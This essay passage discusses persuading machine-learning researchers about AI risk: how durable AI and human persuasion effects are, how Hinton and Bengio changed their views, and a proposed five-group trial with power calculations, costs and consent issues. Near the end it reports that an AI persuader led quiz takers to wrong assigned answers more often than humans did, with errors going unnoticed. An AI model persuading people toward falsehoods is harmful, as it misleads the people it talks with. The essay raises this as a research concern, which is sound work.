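Courtesy could explain some of the yes answers Gates collected. Anonymous surveys don't remove the problem completely, because participants can often guess which answer the researchers want.

One way to check is to ask again much later. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants in the experiments with expert persuaders rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

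The researchers argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That is a good reason to think the AI's remaining 1.9 points are real, but it doesn't show whether the other 11 points were politeness or real changes of mind that faded. The estimate for the human persuaders is uncertain enough that about a quarter of their original effect could have survived. Even that would be a much steeper decline than in the canvassing trial about immigrants, where most of the one-week effect remained after four and a half months.

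Another way to check whether people are just being polite is to see if they will give up money. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Some people might still give a few pence out of politeness. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new bonus, and neither group gave detectably more than the control group.

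### Events

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between two rounds of the AI Impacts survey. According to Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, the median researcher in 2023 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Different people answered the two rounds, but no conversation program talked to enough researchers to cause a shift that large.

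Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, were two of the most prominent researchers to change their public position in those months. Hamilton (2023) reported on May 4, 2023, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, that Hinton, who had just announced he was leaving Google, was having serious second thoughts about his work. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton left partly because of his age, but he had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

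That same week, Hinton told Lazarus, who interviewed him for The Spectator, that he had always "kind of ignored" the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. PaLM, a Google language model, shocked him because it could explain why a joke was funny. In a later talk at the University of Toronto, his reasons for alarm included the rapid progress of ChatGPT and PaLM and the ability of digital systems to copy themselves and share what they learn.

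Bengio's account is more useful, because he had both a text and a person to talk to years before he changed his mind. He told Obsolete that he had supervised the master's degree of David Krueger, who was very worried about AI risk, but hadn't paid much attention to the subject himself. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, which he posted in August 2023, Bengio writes that he understood Russell's arguments but still believed AI research was on a good course, because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away.

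When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then showed clear progress on deliberate reasoning, the ability he had been trying to build into AI for years. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. TIME reports that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable.

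Bengio told Obsolete that Russell's book had started to show him that making AI safe was not easy. Once he thought human-level AI might come soon, he said, "one plus one equals two." He got half of the argument from the book and the other half from ChatGPT, so the student and the book had not failed. But if somebody had asked him six months after he read the book whether it had changed his mind, he would probably have said that it hadn't, or not by much.

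Conversation may also have played some part. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio writes that he had been hearing many arguments from different people and would like someone to convince him not to worry. He also credits Hinton's May 2023 talk in Cambridge with explaining why digital systems would surpass people.

Journalists sought out Hinton and Bengio because they had changed their minds, and both described the change after the fact. LeCun saw the same systems appear and still puts the risk at effectively zero. Hinton's and Bengio's accounts show that events can persuade a researcher after a book and a worried student have failed to, but they don't show how often this happens.

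### A trial with five groups

A randomized trial could test these explanations against one another. Researchers would agree to spend up to an hour either reading or talking before they knew which it would be. They would all state their beliefs and their main objection to the case for AI risk, and a computer would then assign them to one of five groups:

| Group | What its members get |
|---|---|
| No contact | Only the surveys, until the trial ends |
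| Standard text | The same case for AI risk for everyone |
| Chosen text | A text of the same length that answers the reader's stated objection |
| Transcript | A caller's conversation with another researcher who raised that objection |
| Live conversation | A call with the same caller |

Half of the people in each of the two text groups would read during a booked hour. The other half would get a link by email and read it whenever they liked, or not at all. The transcript group would also have a booked hour. Each explanation then has its own comparison:

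| What it isolates | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Tailoring | Chosen text against standard text |
| Interaction | Live conversation against transcript |
| Attention | Booked readers against emailed readers, in the two text groups combined |
| Events | Nothing directly, but subtracting the no-contact group's change removes their effect from the others |

The two texts need about the same number of claims, or the comparison would partly measure the effect of having more information. The transcript also has to answer the reader's own objection, because otherwise the live conversation would differ from it in both tailoring and interaction.

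Putting the caller's name and credentials on every text would control for reputation but not for personal warmth, so any effect of warmth would be counted as part of the effect of interaction. Separating the two would require a sixth group that talks to an equally knowledgeable but colder caller, a role few advocates would want.

A separate team should run the surveys to limit answers given out of politeness. All five groups should answer the same questions before the trial, a week after the reading or call, and again after six months. The main question could be the AI Impacts survey's question about extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, answered from 0 to 100%. A second question could copy DiGiuseppe and Robison, who first asked people to choose between two opposing statements, because some people tend to agree with any single statement. The team should publish its main question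 and comparisons in advance so nobody can pick out lucky results afterwards.

Bengio's case suggests one weakness in this plan. If an argument changes a researcher's mind only when a striking new system appears, every format will look useless after six months without one. The team could reduce this problem by surveying everyone again after the next major event, as long as it keeps the no-contact group out of the program until then.

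### How many researchers it would take

The number of people needed in each group depends on *d*, the difference the trial should be able to detect:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 sets the risk of finding a difference where none exists at 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, a four in five chance of detecting a difference of size *d* if there is one. The points in this table assume that answers have a standard deviation of 20:

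| *d* | Difference in points | People per group | People in two groups | Invitations at a 2.3% response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 98 | 196 | About 8,500 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 392 | 784 | About 34,000 |
| 0.08 | 1.6 | 2,450 | 4,900 | About 213,000 |

A trial with five groups needs two and a half times as many invitations as one with two. Detecting *d* = 0.2 would take about 85,000 invitations, more than four times the 19,874 addresses on the AI Impacts list. At a 2.3% response rate, the list would yield about 457 people, or 91 per group, enough to detect a difference of about *d* = 0.42. If 10% accepted, as in the surveys by Field and AI Impacts, there would be nearly 400 per group, though filling in a survey is a much smaller favor than giving up an hour.

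The formats will also differ less from each other than any of them does from no contact. If a conversation has an effect of 0.4 and a text has two-thirds of that, as in the largest trial with British adults, the difference between them is only 0.13, and detecting it takes about 880 people per group.

Asking about beliefs beforehand reduces the number of participants needed, because the analysis can adjust for much of the disagreement that existed before the trial. If answers before and after have a correlation of *r*, the required number in the table is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.6 over six months, 392 people per group becomes 251. The trial would need to start with more people to allow for dropout. If about 69% returned for the late follow-up, as in the experiments on policy opinions, it would need to start with about 364 per group.

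Dropout is a bigger problem when it differs between groups. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, 47.5% of people left the expert-label group and 42.7% left the AI-label group. If skeptics quit an annoying call more often than a dull article, calls will look more persuasive than they are. The analysis should therefore count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who missed their call. It should also check whether the result holds if everyone who dropped out is assumed to have kept their original belief.

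Paying participants would make recruitment easier and reduce dropout. It might also bring in researchers with little curiosity about AI risk, who are the people advocates most want to learn about. The online participants earned about £12 an hour, and a machine-learning researcher will expect far more. Paying $100 to each participant in five groups of 392 would cost $196,000. The live group's 392 calls would add $392,000 if each cost $1,000, as Arkose estimated for its own calls. Everyone should get the same fee whatever they answer. The results would apply to researchers who are paid for their attention.

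### Whether an AI could make the calls

Using an AI in the live group would save most of the $392,000. Researchers could also start whenever they liked, and every conversation could follow the same instructions. The results with debaters suggest that an AI would be at least as persuasive in text as most people a program could hire.

But it wouldn't reduce the number of researchers needed, which is the harder limit. It also couldn't show what a respected colleague adds. An AI may have less of an advantage with experts. In the experiments on policy, the AI beat human persuaders by 7.0 points with people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points with those who knew more. Neither group knew the issue nearly as well as a machine-learning researcher knows machine learning.

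A cheaper plan would start with AI-led conversations with several thousand computer science students. That could test the effects of tailoring, interaction and attention with enough people to detect fairly small differences. A smaller trial with researchers could then compare live human calls with whichever text worked best. Students haven't built careers on making AI more capable, so any result found in them would still need to be checked with researchers.

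### Disclosure, accuracy and consent

Ballot and colleagues deceived people who had agreed in advance to take part in deceptive studies, then told them the truth and let them withdraw their data. A trial with researchers would not need deception. The organizers can explain in the invitation that the study compares ways of presenting the case for AI risk, and name its funder. Some skeptics will decline, and those who accept can guess which answers an advocate would like. But all five groups would have the same information, so the comparisons between them would be fair. If an AI leads the conversations, participants should know that too.

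Claims need outside checking because listeners can't be relied on to catch errors. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), an AI and paid human persuaders pushed quiz takers toward assigned answers. When the assigned answer was wrong, people chose it 46% of the time with the AI and 35% with a human. Whoever runs a trial should check the texts before anyone reads them, check the conversations afterwards, and send corrections to anyone who heard a false claim. Callers and texts should also present the best objections fairly, because a higher estimate of AI risk isn't necessarily more accurate.

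Sharing the transcripts also raises a problem of consent. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the experiments with debaters, doesn't allow its researchers to share most transcripts with outsiders, partly because they often contain personal information. Many AI researchers know each other's work, so removing a name may not hide who is speaking. Anyone whose conversation the transcript group will read should be able to edit it first or refuse to share it.

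Even the smallest five-group version, sized to detect *d* = 0.4, would need about 21,000 invitations at a 2.3% response rate, slightly more than the whole AI Impacts list. A careless trial could put much of the field off the subject, so the team should first test its invitation and calls on a few dozen people.
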